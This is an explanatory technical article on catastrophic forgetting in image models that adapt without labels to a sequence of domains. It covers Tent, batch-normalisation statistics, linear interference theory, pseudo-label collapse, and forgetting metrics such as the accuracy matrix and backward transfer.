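# Catastrophic forgetting in models that adapt to a sequence of domains, and how prototypes, replay and slow teachers counter it

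## A deployed model that keeps learning

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's rapid loss of earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s, at first in small networks that learned one list of facts after another. It matters in practice for models that keep learning after release, because they meet one set of new conditions after another and usually cannot return to their original training data.

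In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested a network that assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel of a street scene. They took a network trained on clear-weather photographs, fed it 400 unlabelled images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in that order, and ran through this cycle ten times. They scored it on how far the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, where 100 is perfect. With its weights frozen, the network scored 69.1 in fog in every cycle. When it adapted to each image using a method called Tent, its fog score was 69.0 in the first cycle, 66.5 in the fourth and 61.8 in the tenth. It had seen 4,000 images of fog by the end, but handled fog worse than if it had never adapted. Its night score fell more steeply, from 40.2 in the first cycle to 29.8 in the tenth.

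The model uses the same weights for all these conditions, so an update that suits tonight's images also changes the weights it relied on in this morning's fog. Without labels, nothing in the stream shows that the model has become worse in fog.

Some terms recur throughout. A domain is a set of inputs that come from one distribution, such as photographs taken in fog. The source model is the model as its makers trained and released it, before any adaptation in use. Distribution shift means that the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training data. The literature on adapting in use deals mostly with one form of it, covariate shift, in which the inputs $x$ change while the relation between an input and its label $y$ stays the same:

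$$p_{\text{source}}(x) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

A pedestrian in fog produces different pixels but is still a pedestrian.

### Where the term comes from

In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting in neural networks would be fairly mild, because the many small weight changes that serve a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). McCloskey and Cohen showed otherwise in 1989, in an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%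 within five learning trials and to 1% within ten, and by 15 trials it got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic". Ratcliff reported similar losses in other networks in 1990.

Both papers blamed the shared weights, which also allow a network to generalise. The network has enough capacity for both sets of facts, since it can learn them if the trainer mixes them. The old knowledge is not always lost, either. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found deeper forgetting.

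### Learning with labels and without them

Research on sequences of domains divides by whether the model is given labels, as it is in domain-incremental learning. Van de Ven and Tolias named this setting in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). The task stays the same, the distribution of the inputs changes, and at test time the model isn't told which domain an input belongs to. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning to drive in one kind of weather after another. They distinguish domain-incremental learning from task-incremental learning, where the model always knows which task it faces and can keep separate parts for each, and from class-incremental learning, where the list of classes grows. Usually the trainer has unrestricted access to the current domain's labelled data and no access to earlier data, except for what a memory buffer holds. The model must then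 do well on every domain so far.

Continual test-time adaptation takes the labels away. Wang, Fink and colleagues posed this setting in 2022, in the paper that introduced the method CoTTA. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, define it as follows. A source model with weights $\theta_S$ meets a sequence of domains $T_1, \dots, T_K$ and receives no notice of where one ends and the next begins. At each step $t$ a batch of unlabelled inputs $x_t$ arrives. The model predicts, and then takes a gradient step on some loss $\mathcal{L}$ that needs no labels, with learning rate $\alpha$:

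$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t; \theta_t), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta_S$$

A deployed model that keeps learning receives each batch only once and often has time for just one update on it. It usually cannot use the source data either. A company may release the model without them for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and processing them again during deployment may take too much computation.

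Without outside labels, the model has to supply its own training signal. A common one is the pseudo-label, which the model predicts and then uses as a training target. If the prediction is wrong, the update reinforces the mistake.

"Forgetting" also means different things in the two settings. In domain-incremental learning, it means losing what the model learned from earlier domains in the sequence. In continual test-time adaptation, it can mean that too, but Maharana and colleagues note that most methods are mainly meant to protect the source model's original knowledge. A method can do this and still lose everything the model learned while adapting to an earlier domain, such as foggy weather.

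Research on the unlabelled setting has grown quickly, from 19 papers in 2022 to 217 in 2025 by Maharana and colleagues' count. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places it in a broader category, treating test-time adaptation as a special case of test-time learning, which covers any lasting change to a model's state during use. The survey distinguishes test-time learning from test-time scaling, where a model does better on a problem by spending more computation on it, usually without any lasting change.

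### Corrupted images as stand-ins for new domains

Most experiments in this field do not use real weather. They use photographs that a program has degraded, from a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built to test classifiers with frozen weights. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
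- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each type of corruption imitates something that happens to cameras. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Each type has five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies the corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C apply them to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Each has 10,000 test images.

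For continual adaptation, experimenters treat each corruption type as a domain. The standard stream runs through all 15 at the highest severity, with 10,000 images per type for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, and switches abruptly from one to the next. This makes results easy to compare, but the CIFAR streams show the same 10,000 pictures fifteen times under different corruptions, so the mix of objects never changes, whereas it would change when a car leaves a city for a motorway. Hendrycks and Dietterich also said that networks should not train on the corrupted images, and an adapting model does, though without labels. Its scores therefore measure something different from those of a frozen model, and a fair comparison has to state which kind of model produced them.

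### Batch normalisation

Many of the methods act on one component of image networks, the batch normalisation layer. It works on each channel of the network's internal signals separately, in two steps. It first subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta$$

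The layer calculates the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from data and learns the weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ through gradient steps. During training, it recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each batch. In ordinary use, it switches to stored values that summarise the whole training set.

Those stored values are wrong for foggy images. Fog changes the mean and spread of the signals in a channel, so after normalisation they no longer have the mean of zero and variance of one that every later layer depends on. The error carries through to the features, the vector the network computes just before its final classification layer. A simple remedy is to discard the stored statistics and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the incoming images, which needs no labels or training.

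In 2022 experiments by Wang, Fink and colleagues on CIFAR10-C, recomputing the statistics on each batch cut the average error over the 15 corruptions from 43.5%, for the unadapted source model, to 20.4%. The error fell from 72.3% to 28.1% under Gaussian noise, and from 9.3% to 8.4% under changed brightness, which had done little harm to begin with. The basic reason to adapt a model after release is that it can otherwise lose half its potential accuracy on some inputs because of a mismatch that recomputing a few averages would fix.

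How many images those averages need is a question that Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, examined on ImageNet-C. With only the new statistics, their network needed about 8 images to do better than the unadapted version, and the gain levelled off at around 16 to 32. For smaller batches they blended old and new, treating the source statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images:

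$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $n$ is the number of new images, and likewise for the variance. With $N = 16$, even a single image helped.

This remedy does not always help. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion images from Instagram. The benefit almost disappeared for the smaller of these, and the larger one got slightly worse, which suggests that a model with broad enough training has less need to adapt. On the driving network, which has a single batch normalisation layer and received its images one at a time, recomputing the statistics lowered the score in fog from 69.1 to 62.3.

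Recomputed statistics have the advantage that they don't cause forgetting, because they depend only on the current batch. Damage can build up only when a method changes something that persists from one batch to the next. With recomputed statistics, the driving network scored 62.3 in fog in both the first cycle and the tenth.

### Tent and entropy minimisation

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, changes the scales and shifts as well. Many later methods build on it. Its training signal is the entropy of the model's own prediction $\hat{y}$, a measure of how undecided the prediction is:

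$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_{c} p(\hat{y}_c) \log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

Here $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. With three classes, a prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 1.03 (using natural logarithms), and one of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.39. Entropy minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the entropy, which makes the model more confident. It amounts to training on a soft pseudo-label, where the target is the model's own full set of probabilities.

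Before the stream begins, Tent discards the source model's normalisation statistics and freezes every weight except the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the total. One update then runs as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled images enters, 128 at a time in the CIFAR experiments and 64 for ImageNet.
2. Each normalisation layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from this batch and applies its current $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
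3. The network outputs its predictions, which count as its final answers for these images.
4. The method averages the entropy of the predictions over the batch and computes the gradient with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
5. It moves each of them a small step against the gradient, for example $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha\, \partial H / \partial \gamma$. The new values take effect with the next batch.

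The batch matters for more than the statistics. On a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to put all the probability on the class the model already favors, which teaches it nothing. Tent avoids that shortcut by making many images share the same adjustment. However, the model can still reach zero entropy by giving every image the same class with full confidence, which is an extreme case of what the field calls collapse.

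The argument that greater confidence brings accuracy is empirical. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right, and stronger corruption raises both the entropy and the error. But across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR100-C, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the supervised loss. Tent still reached an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. It failed on harder shifts. For a model trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model.

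In those corruption tests, Tent restarted from the source model for each type. Wang, Fink and colleagues instead ran it continuously through all 15 types on CIFAR10-C and measured the online error, which is the error on each batch as it arrives. The error was 20.7%, so the gradient steps gave no improvement over the 20.4% achieved by recomputing statistics alone. A second version, which used knowledge of when the corruption changed to reset to the source weights each time, reached 18.6%. Continuing worked better early in the stream. On shot noise, the second type, the continuing version misclassified 20.6% of the images and the restarting one 23.5%, presumably because adapting to one kind of noise helps with another. By the twelfth type, reduced contrast, the continuing version was worse, with an error of 20.3% against 12.1%.

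## How adapting to new domains damages earlier knowledge

Papers on adaptation during use often report a single falling score as forgetting, although three different kinds of damage can cause it. We can tell them apart using $E_D(\theta)$, the error that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on domain $D$. The source model has weights $\theta_S$, the current model has weights $\theta_t$, and $\theta_j$ are the weights when the model finished adapting to an earlier domain $j$.

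- Loss on the source domain is $E_S(\theta_t) - E_S(\theta_S)$. A network trained in clear weather adapts to fog and afterwards does worse in clear weather.
- Loss on an earlier target domain is $E_j(\theta_t) - E_j(\theta_j)$. The network adapts to fog, then to night, and no longer handles fog as well as it did.
- Collapse is a failure on the data now arriving. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use the word for a model that predicts only a few classes whatever the input. Other papers use it for any adapted model that does worse than the source model. The usual cause is error accumulation, in which wrong pseudo-labels train the model and the model then produces more wrong pseudo-labels.

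Forgetting and error accumulation are easy to confuse, as in the driving network that adapted with Tent. Its score in fog fell over ten cycles of weather, and at least part of that loss probably came from error accumulation rather than forgetting. Wang, Fink and colleagues also recorded a fall in rain from 60.1 to 51.9 and in snow from 57.3 to 47.8, and they took each score while the network was adapting to that condition. If the network had only been forgetting fog as it adapted to night, its night score would have held steady, but it got worse in every condition.

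Two small models isolate the causes. The first forgets even when every label is correct and it fits each new domain perfectly, while the second collapses without any change of domain.

### Interference in a linear model

A model has two weights, which start at (1, 0). It multiplies each weight by the corresponding input and adds the products. Domain A consists of one example, the input (1, 0) with the target 1, which the model predicts correctly. Domain B also has one example, the input (1, 1) with the target 0, for which the model predicts 1. Gradient descent on B's squared error lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the prediction for B is 0. The prediction for A is now 0.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25.

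The model could have fit both domains exactly with the weights (1, −1). But any pair of weights that adds up to zero fits B equally well, and gradient descent stops at the pair nearest to its starting point. Training on B damages what the model learned from A because both domains use the first weight. If B's input had been (0, 1), training would have changed only the second weight, and the model's predictions on A would have stayed the same.

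A second pass over both domains reduces the error on A. Training on A moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and training on B then moves them to (0.75, −0.75). The squared error on A is now down to 0.0625, and each further pass divides it by four. Replay, which mixes stored examples into later training, relies on the same effect.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general theory. Their motivating case was a pedestrian detector that trains in one country after another. A linear model with weights $w$ learns the tasks in turn and trains on each until it fits perfectly. If $X_t$ holds the inputs of the task at step $t$ and $y_t$ holds its targets, training ends at the closest weights that fit:

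$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_{t-1}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t$$

The weights that fit a task form a flat set, such as the line $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ for domain B, and training moves the model to the nearest point in that set. If some weights $w^\star$ fit every task, this step never moves the model further from $w^\star$. In the example, where $w^\star$ is (1, −1), training on B raised the error on A from 0 to 0.25 but halved the squared distance to $w^\star$ from 1 to 0.5. A model can thus lose accuracy on an old domain while getting closer to a solution for all of them.

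How much it loses depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the inputs of the two domains. With one example per domain, an input of length 1 for A, and a model that lies at distance 1 from the joint solution after first learning A, the squared error on A after $n$ passes is

$$(\cos^2 \varphi)^{2n-1}\,(1 - \cos^2 \varphi)$$

The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, the worst angle after a single pass, and give an error of 0.25 after one pass and 0.0625 after two. The model forgets nothing at 0°, where the domains use the weights in the same proportions, or at 90°, where they use them independently. Similar domains do little harm at first, but returning to a domain also corrects little of the error. At 10°, the error is 0.029 after one pass and still 0.017 after ten, by which point the error at 45° has dropped below one millionth.

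With many tasks, the order matters too. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which each task appears once and the model forgets almost everything. Each task closely resembles the one before, so the weights barely move toward a solution that fits all the tasks, and the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. A long, gradual drift can therefore be very damaging even if each domain differs little from the one before.

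If tasks keep returning, in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting falls towards zero. The 2022 bound for random order was $9(d - \bar{r})/k$ after $k$ steps, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\bar{r}$ the average number of independent examples in a task. This bound is weak for networks with millions of weights. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on $d$, but their bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$. They also showed that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task repeats.

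The fitting procedure matches a method that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving linear equations one at a time, so a result about one applies to the other. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, proved the optimal rate of $1/k$ for the random-order version. Two AI systems did most of the work: Gemini Deep Think found a connection to another branch of mathematics, and ChatGPT Pro turned it into a proof. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then gave a simpler argument and an explicit bound on expected forgetting:

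$$\frac{10\,\|w_1 - w^\star\|^2}{k}$$

where $w_1$ stands for the starting weights and the loss on a task is half the squared distance to the weights that fit it. A model that starts at distance 1 from a joint solution has an expected forgetting of at most 0.01 after 1,000 tasks, however many weights it has.

Random order beat a fixed cycle in a collection of 128 tasks designed in the 2022 paper to be hard for cycles. But Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, show that the cycle is faster when the equations are only weakly correlated.

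All these guarantees assume that one set of weights fits every domain, that the model trains to a perfect fit each time, and that the labels are correct. A deployed model usually has no labels. Suppose the model in the example returns to A with the weights (0.5, −0.5) and has to use its own prediction, 0.5, as the target. The error is then zero and the weights don't change, so training on A again repairs none of the damage.

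### Collapse in a model that labels its own data

Adapting again to domains a model has already seen can also increase its error. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) ran several adaptation methods through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR10-C twenty times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. RoTTA, a method designed for such streams, had an average error of 24.6% on the first visit, compared with 43.5% for the source model. Its error passed the source model's on the seventh visit and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. By then it labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled the vehicles "airplane". On ImageNet-C its error fell from 68.3% to 61.8% by the third visit and then climbed to 99.6%, so a test that stopped after three visits would have missed the failure.

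To explain this pattern, Hoang and colleagues analysed a classifier simple enough for exact calculation. Its inputs are single numbers from two bell-shaped clusters. Class 0 has mean $\mu_0$ and makes up a share $p_0$ of the data, and class 1 has mean $\mu_1$ and share $p_1$. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and starts with the correct values. At every step it does the following:

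1. It gives each new point the label of the class that makes the point more likely under the current estimates.
2. It averages the points that received label $y$.
3. It moves the stored mean of class $y$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that average, and does the same for the variance:

$$\hat{\mu}_{y,t} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mu}_{y,t-1} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \hat{Y}_t = y]$$

If no point receives label $y$, that class keeps its old estimate. The update is an exponential moving average, which many adaptation methods also use for a teacher network.

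To imitate bad pseudo-labels, the researchers flip some correct 1s to 0s. They write $\epsilon_t$ for the share of the points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. They call it the false-negative rate, though that term usually means the share of class-1 points that a classifier labels 0. Because of the flips, the points labelled 0 have a mean of $(1-\epsilon_t)\mu_0 + \epsilon_t\mu_1$, and the stored mean of class 0 drifts towards class 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance that still separates it, on average, from $\mu_1$. The theorem bounds the change in one step:

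$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0 \left( |\mu_0 - \mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1 - \epsilon_t} \right)$$

When the right-hand side is negative, the stored mean of class 0 moves closer to class 1. That happens whenever

$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}$$

and the classifier collapses if the condition keeps holding while $\epsilon_t$ rises to its maximum, $p_1$.

The simulation in the paper used $\mu_0 = 0$, $\mu_1 = 2$, equal shares and $\alpha = 0.05$. At the start $d$ is 2, so the condition is $\epsilon_t > 0$ and any error starts the drift. With $\epsilon_t = 0.1$, the first step changes $d$ by $0.05 \times 0.5 \times (2 - 2/0.9)$, or about −0.0056. If $\epsilon_t$ stayed at 0.1, the drift would end at $d = 1.8$, with the stored mean at 0.2 instead of 0. The mean moves past 0.2 only if the error rate exceeds 0.1, and past 0.6 only if it exceeds 0.3.

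The drift itself can cause those extra errors. When the stored mean of class 0 moves to 0.2, the boundary halfway between the two means moves from 1 to 1.1. If both clusters keep a variance of 1, the share of class-1 points on the wrong side rises from about 16% to 18%. Eventually the model labels every point 0, half of these labels are wrong, and class 0 has become a wide cluster with mean 1 and variance 2, covering all the data.

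In a simulation that followed this course, Hoang and colleagues fed a classifier 6,000 points, ten at a time, and flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step. The share of points predicted as class 0 and $\epsilon_t$ both rose until the two clusters merged. Without the flips, the same classifier stayed accurate.

The theorem describes what follows from given error rates, but does not prove that those rates must rise. The evidence that they rise comes from the simulation, and the analysis allows mistakes in only one direction. It still shows that collapse can happen without a new domain, because the data it assumes follow the same distribution throughout. New domains make collapse more likely because the model labels unfamiliar images less accurately.

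The analysis isolates four factors, of which two belong to the data and two to the algorithm.

Class balance affects the updates through $p_0$, which scales every step. When pictures of one class arrive in a row, that class dominates whole batches and its estimate changes fastest.

The separation between the classes, $|\mu_0 - \mu_1|$, has an indirect effect. Dividing the inequality by this separation shows that the drift, as a fraction of the separation, doesn't depend on its size. But a smaller separation makes the classes easier to confuse. With variances of 1, a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies 16% of each class when the means are 2 apart and 31% when they are 1 apart. Similarly, when RoTTA collapsed, the classes that merged tended to be those whose features were already similar in the source model.

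A smaller update rate $\alpha$ slows the drift, but for a constant error rate the stored mean ends up in the same place. Speed can still matter a lot in a real network. In experiments in *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026), raising Tent's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 on CIFAR100-C, with batches of 64, increased its error from 35.6% to 73.3%.

The false-negative rate $\epsilon_t$ determines whether the drift continues. A deployed model cannot compute this rate without labels, so PeTTA, a method Hoang and colleagues built on this analysis, instead tracks how far the model's features have moved from the source model's. It adapts more cautiously as the distance grows.

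### Tent's decline on CIFAR100-C

Wang, Fink and colleagues reported their steepest decline for Tent on CIFAR100-C, where it adapted through all 15 corruptions without a reset. The table shows the percentage of images Tent misclassified at four points in the stream.

| Position and corruption | Source model | Recomputed statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 42.1 | 37.2 |
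| 5, frosted glass | 54.1 | 41.9 | 51.2 |
| 10, fog | 50.3 | 41.5 | 71.1 |
| 15, JPEG compression | 41.2 | 41.2 | 90.4 |

Tent began with the lowest error of the three, but from the sixth corruption onwards it did worse than the unadapted source model on every type. It finished with 90.4% error on JPEG-compressed images. The source model misclassified only 41.2% of the same images, so JPEG compression does not explain Tent's high error.

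This is collapse in the looser sense, in which an adapted model falls below the source model. Collapse in the strict sense depends on how many classes the network still predicted, which can't be determined from error rates alone. With 100 equally common classes, a network that always predicted the same class would have an error of 99%, so one that was right on 9.6% of the images must still have predicted at least ten classes.

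The figures are online errors, which count mistakes on images as they arrive, so they do not measure forgetting. Nobody retested the model on Gaussian noise after the fifteenth corruption to see whether its error had changed from 37.2%. In work on linear models, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues make the same distinction between forgetting, the error of the final model on earlier tasks, and regret, the error of each successive model on the next task. The two can differ widely. The linear model in the example forgot part of A while it fitted B perfectly, and a network could score well on JPEG images after losing everything it had gained on noise. We can infer that Tent probably did forget a great deal here, because a network that gets nine images in ten wrong is unlikely to have kept its earlier skills.

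### Changes that vanish and changes that last

Kim and colleagues measured the loss of source-domain accuracy directly by repeating the CIFAR100-C stream with a different network and testing it on clean images after each corruption. When the batch normalisation statistics were recomputed without any training, the clean error stayed between 27.4% and 28.0%, since those statistics last for only one batch. With Tent, the clean error rose from 26.7% after the first corruption to 33.7% after the tenth and 48.4% after the fifteenth. Both versions recompute the statistics, so the difference must come from the scales and shifts that Tent trains. Changes to these parameters stay in the network until later training happens to reverse them or a reset removes them.

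The same experiment suggests that forgetting added to the general decline. On the last corruption, which Tent was adapting to, its error was 57.3%, about 13 percentage points higher than that of the version that only recomputed statistics. On clean images, the domain it had left behind, the gap was 21 points.

Some methods keep a running average of the statistics instead of recomputing them for each batch. Hoang and colleagues update theirs by 5% per batch, so the weight of a previous domain halves about every 14 batches. Traces of fog linger for a while but fade on their own. The statistics also don't depend directly on the model's predicted labels, so a wrong pseudo-label cannot feed back into them as it does into trained weights.

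Lasting changes do not always damage earlier knowledge. Kim and colleagues' own method, AcTTA, trains the shape of the network's activation functions, the non-linear functions that each layer applies to its signals. It used the same entropy objective as Tent and also kept its updates from batch to batch, but its clean error was 28.4% after the first corruption and 28.3% after the last.

### Which layers suffer first

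If the layers where damage begins were known, a method could protect them and let the others adapt freely. The evidence on where damage begins differs between models trained on labelled sequences and models that label their own data.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that when models train on a sequence of labelled data, forgetting occurs mostly in the layers nearest the output. Its experiments trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn and compared each layer's signals before and after the second task. The signals changed considerably in the layers near the output but hardly at all in those near the input. Experiments that froze or reset individual layers supported the same conclusion.

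*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes exceptions in which the early layers cause the loss and the deeper ones remain intact because they do the same job for every task. It suggests that the findings differ because this effect holds in networks with far more weights than they need, whereas the 2020 study used a network with its layers cut to a quarter of their normal width.

These findings also may not apply to changes in weather. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) points out that the studies attributing forgetting to the deeper layers looked at class-incremental learning, where new classes keep arriving. New classes require new outputs, so large changes near the output are expected. Fog changes how the classes look but not which classes there are, so it should affect the early layers more.

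Forgetting at the output layer can begin in earlier layers. *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Lesort, George and Rish, 2021) lists three ways in which the output layer forgets. Training may change its weights, old and new knowledge may interfere within it, or the features it receives may change (projection drift). Tent freezes the output layer, but the scales and shifts that Tent trains alter the features, which the frozen layer can then misclassify.

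When models label their own data, wrong labels also cause damage. Lim and colleagues cite research on training with incorrect labels, which found that the corruption starts near the output and that layers near the input resist it for longer. Their method therefore resets the layers closest to the output first.

Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they varied how far into a network AcTTA's trainable activation functions extended. Extending them from three quarters of the depth to the full depth raised the error from 35.1% to 45.0% in the network used for CIFAR100-C. The same change raised the error on ImageNet-C from 57.8% to 65.8% in a vision transformer, an image network without batch normalisation, but made almost no difference in a third network, ResNet50. The best depth varied so much between networks that the researchers could not predict where adaptation should stop.

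## How forgetting is measured over long domain sequences

A model's score on snow does not reveal whether it can still handle fog. To find out, experimenters have to go back and test it on fog again. If they re-test every earlier domain after each stage of a sequence, the results form an accuracy matrix. Its entry $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on domain $j$ after the model has adapted to domain $i$. Here is an invented example with three domains:

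| | Accuracy on domain 1 | Accuracy on domain 2 | Accuracy on domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After adapting to domain 1 | 80 | | |
| After adapting to domain 2 | 74 | 70 | |
| After adapting to domain 3 | 65 | 68 | 75 |

The forgetting measure compares the last row with the best earlier score in each column. Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, define it after $k$ domains as

$$f_{k,j} = \max_{l \in \{1,\dots,k-1\}} \left( a_{l,j} - a_{k,j} \right), \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_{k,j}$$

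In the example, the model has lost 80 − 65 = 15 points on domain 1 and 70 − 68 = 2 points on domain 2, so its average forgetting is 8.5 points. Domain 3 doesn't count, because the model has only just adapted to it. The average of the last row, 69.3, is the final mean accuracy.

A related measure, backward transfer, compares the last row with the score each domain had right after the model adapted to it:

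$$B_k = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left( a_{k,j} - a_{j,j} \right)$$

Backward transfer here is −8.5, the negative of the forgetting, because the model did best on both earlier domains right after adapting to them. This relation no longer holds when adapting to a later domain improves the score on an earlier one. If the scores on domain 1 had been 80, 86 and 83, forgetting would be 3 points, the drop from the best score of 86, and backward transfer would be +3, the gain over the initial 80.

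Most papers on continual test-time adaptation use online error as their main metric, rather than either of these. Online error corresponds roughly to the diagonal of the matrix. In the example, the diagonal averages 75, almost six points above the final mean accuracy, and it would still average 75 if accuracy on domain 1 had later fallen to 20.

Low forgetting does not by itself show that a method works well. A frozen model has zero forgetting because its score on each domain never changes. If a frozen model scored 60, 55 and 58 on the three domains, the adapting model would still be better on every one of them, even after forgetting. An adapting model can also have low forgetting and poor accuracy. In the 20 passes through CIFAR10-C by Hoang and colleagues, the ROID method had an error of 72.7% on both the first visit and the last, far above the source model's 43.5%. Reports of forgetting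 should therefore include the model's accuracy, and preferably that of the frozen source model as well.

### Re-testing without changing the model

A model that adapts during use changes whenever it processes a batch, including during a test. If experimenters test the live model on fog images, it begins adapting to fog again. Its accuracy on the later images then reflects how fast it relearns, and the test also changes the model that continues to the next domain. Experimenters can avoid both problems by copying the model after each domain, switching off all updates in the copy, testing it and discarding it.

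The test images should not appear in the stream. For the CIFAR streams, this means setting aside every corrupted version of a photograph, because a model that has adapted to a picture with fog has already seen its content when the same picture appears with snow.

Even with frozen weights, a batch normalisation layer needs a mean and variance, which could come from the source training set, the last domain in the stream or the re-test images. Statistics left over from night scenes would lower the score in fog even if no trained weight had changed, and the drop would disappear as soon as the layer updated them. To measure only lasting damage, testers can recompute the statistics on the re-test images, with the same batch size and a balanced mix of classes for every model.

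The source model also needs recomputed statistics. Recomputing them more than halves its error on CIFAR10-C, so an adapted copy could have forgotten a great deal and still beat a source model that uses its stored statistics. Evaluating with carried-over statistics is also useful in practice, because it measures how well the model will do on the first images after a sudden change of weather.

### Accuracy on the source domain

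Filling in the whole matrix takes many tests, and some experiments follow a single column. Kim and colleagues argue that every evaluation should include accuracy on the source domain. They do not say which normalisation statistics they used when they re-tested their CIFAR100-C networks on clean images. But the version that only recomputes statistics had an almost constant clean error, which suggests that the statistics came from the clean images. Statistics left over from the 15 different corruptions would have made that error vary.

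The reference score for measuring forgetting has to come from before the stream starts. CoTTA, which Wang and colleagues proposed along with the continual setting, had an error on clean data of 34.3% after the first corruption and 34.1% after the last, so comparing later scores with earlier ones would show no forgetting. But the version that only recomputes statistics averaged 27.6%, so CoTTA had already lost almost seven points by the end of the first corruption and never recovered them.

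AcTTA's error on clean photographs fell from 28.4% to 24.8% by the seventh corruption, then rose almost back to where it started. Adapting to corrupted photographs had improved the network on clean ones, but a single test at the end would not have shown that improvement or its later loss.

AcTTA replaces each activation function $\phi$, such as the common ReLU, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, with an adjustable version:

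$$g(x) = \phi(u) + u\,\big( (1-s)\,\lambda_{\text{neg}} + s\,\lambda_{\text{pos}} \big), \qquad u = x - c, \quad s = \sigma(\beta u)$$

The value $c$ moves the point at which the function switches on, while $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ add slope far below and far above that point. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight $s$ blends between the two slopes, and $\beta$ sets how quickly. All three values start at zero, so the network begins as an exact copy of the source model. In networks with batch normalisation, the default version trains only these values, one set per channel, and leaves the scales and shifts frozen. It trains 3,408 numbers in the network used for CIFAR10-C, compared with 17,952 for Tent.

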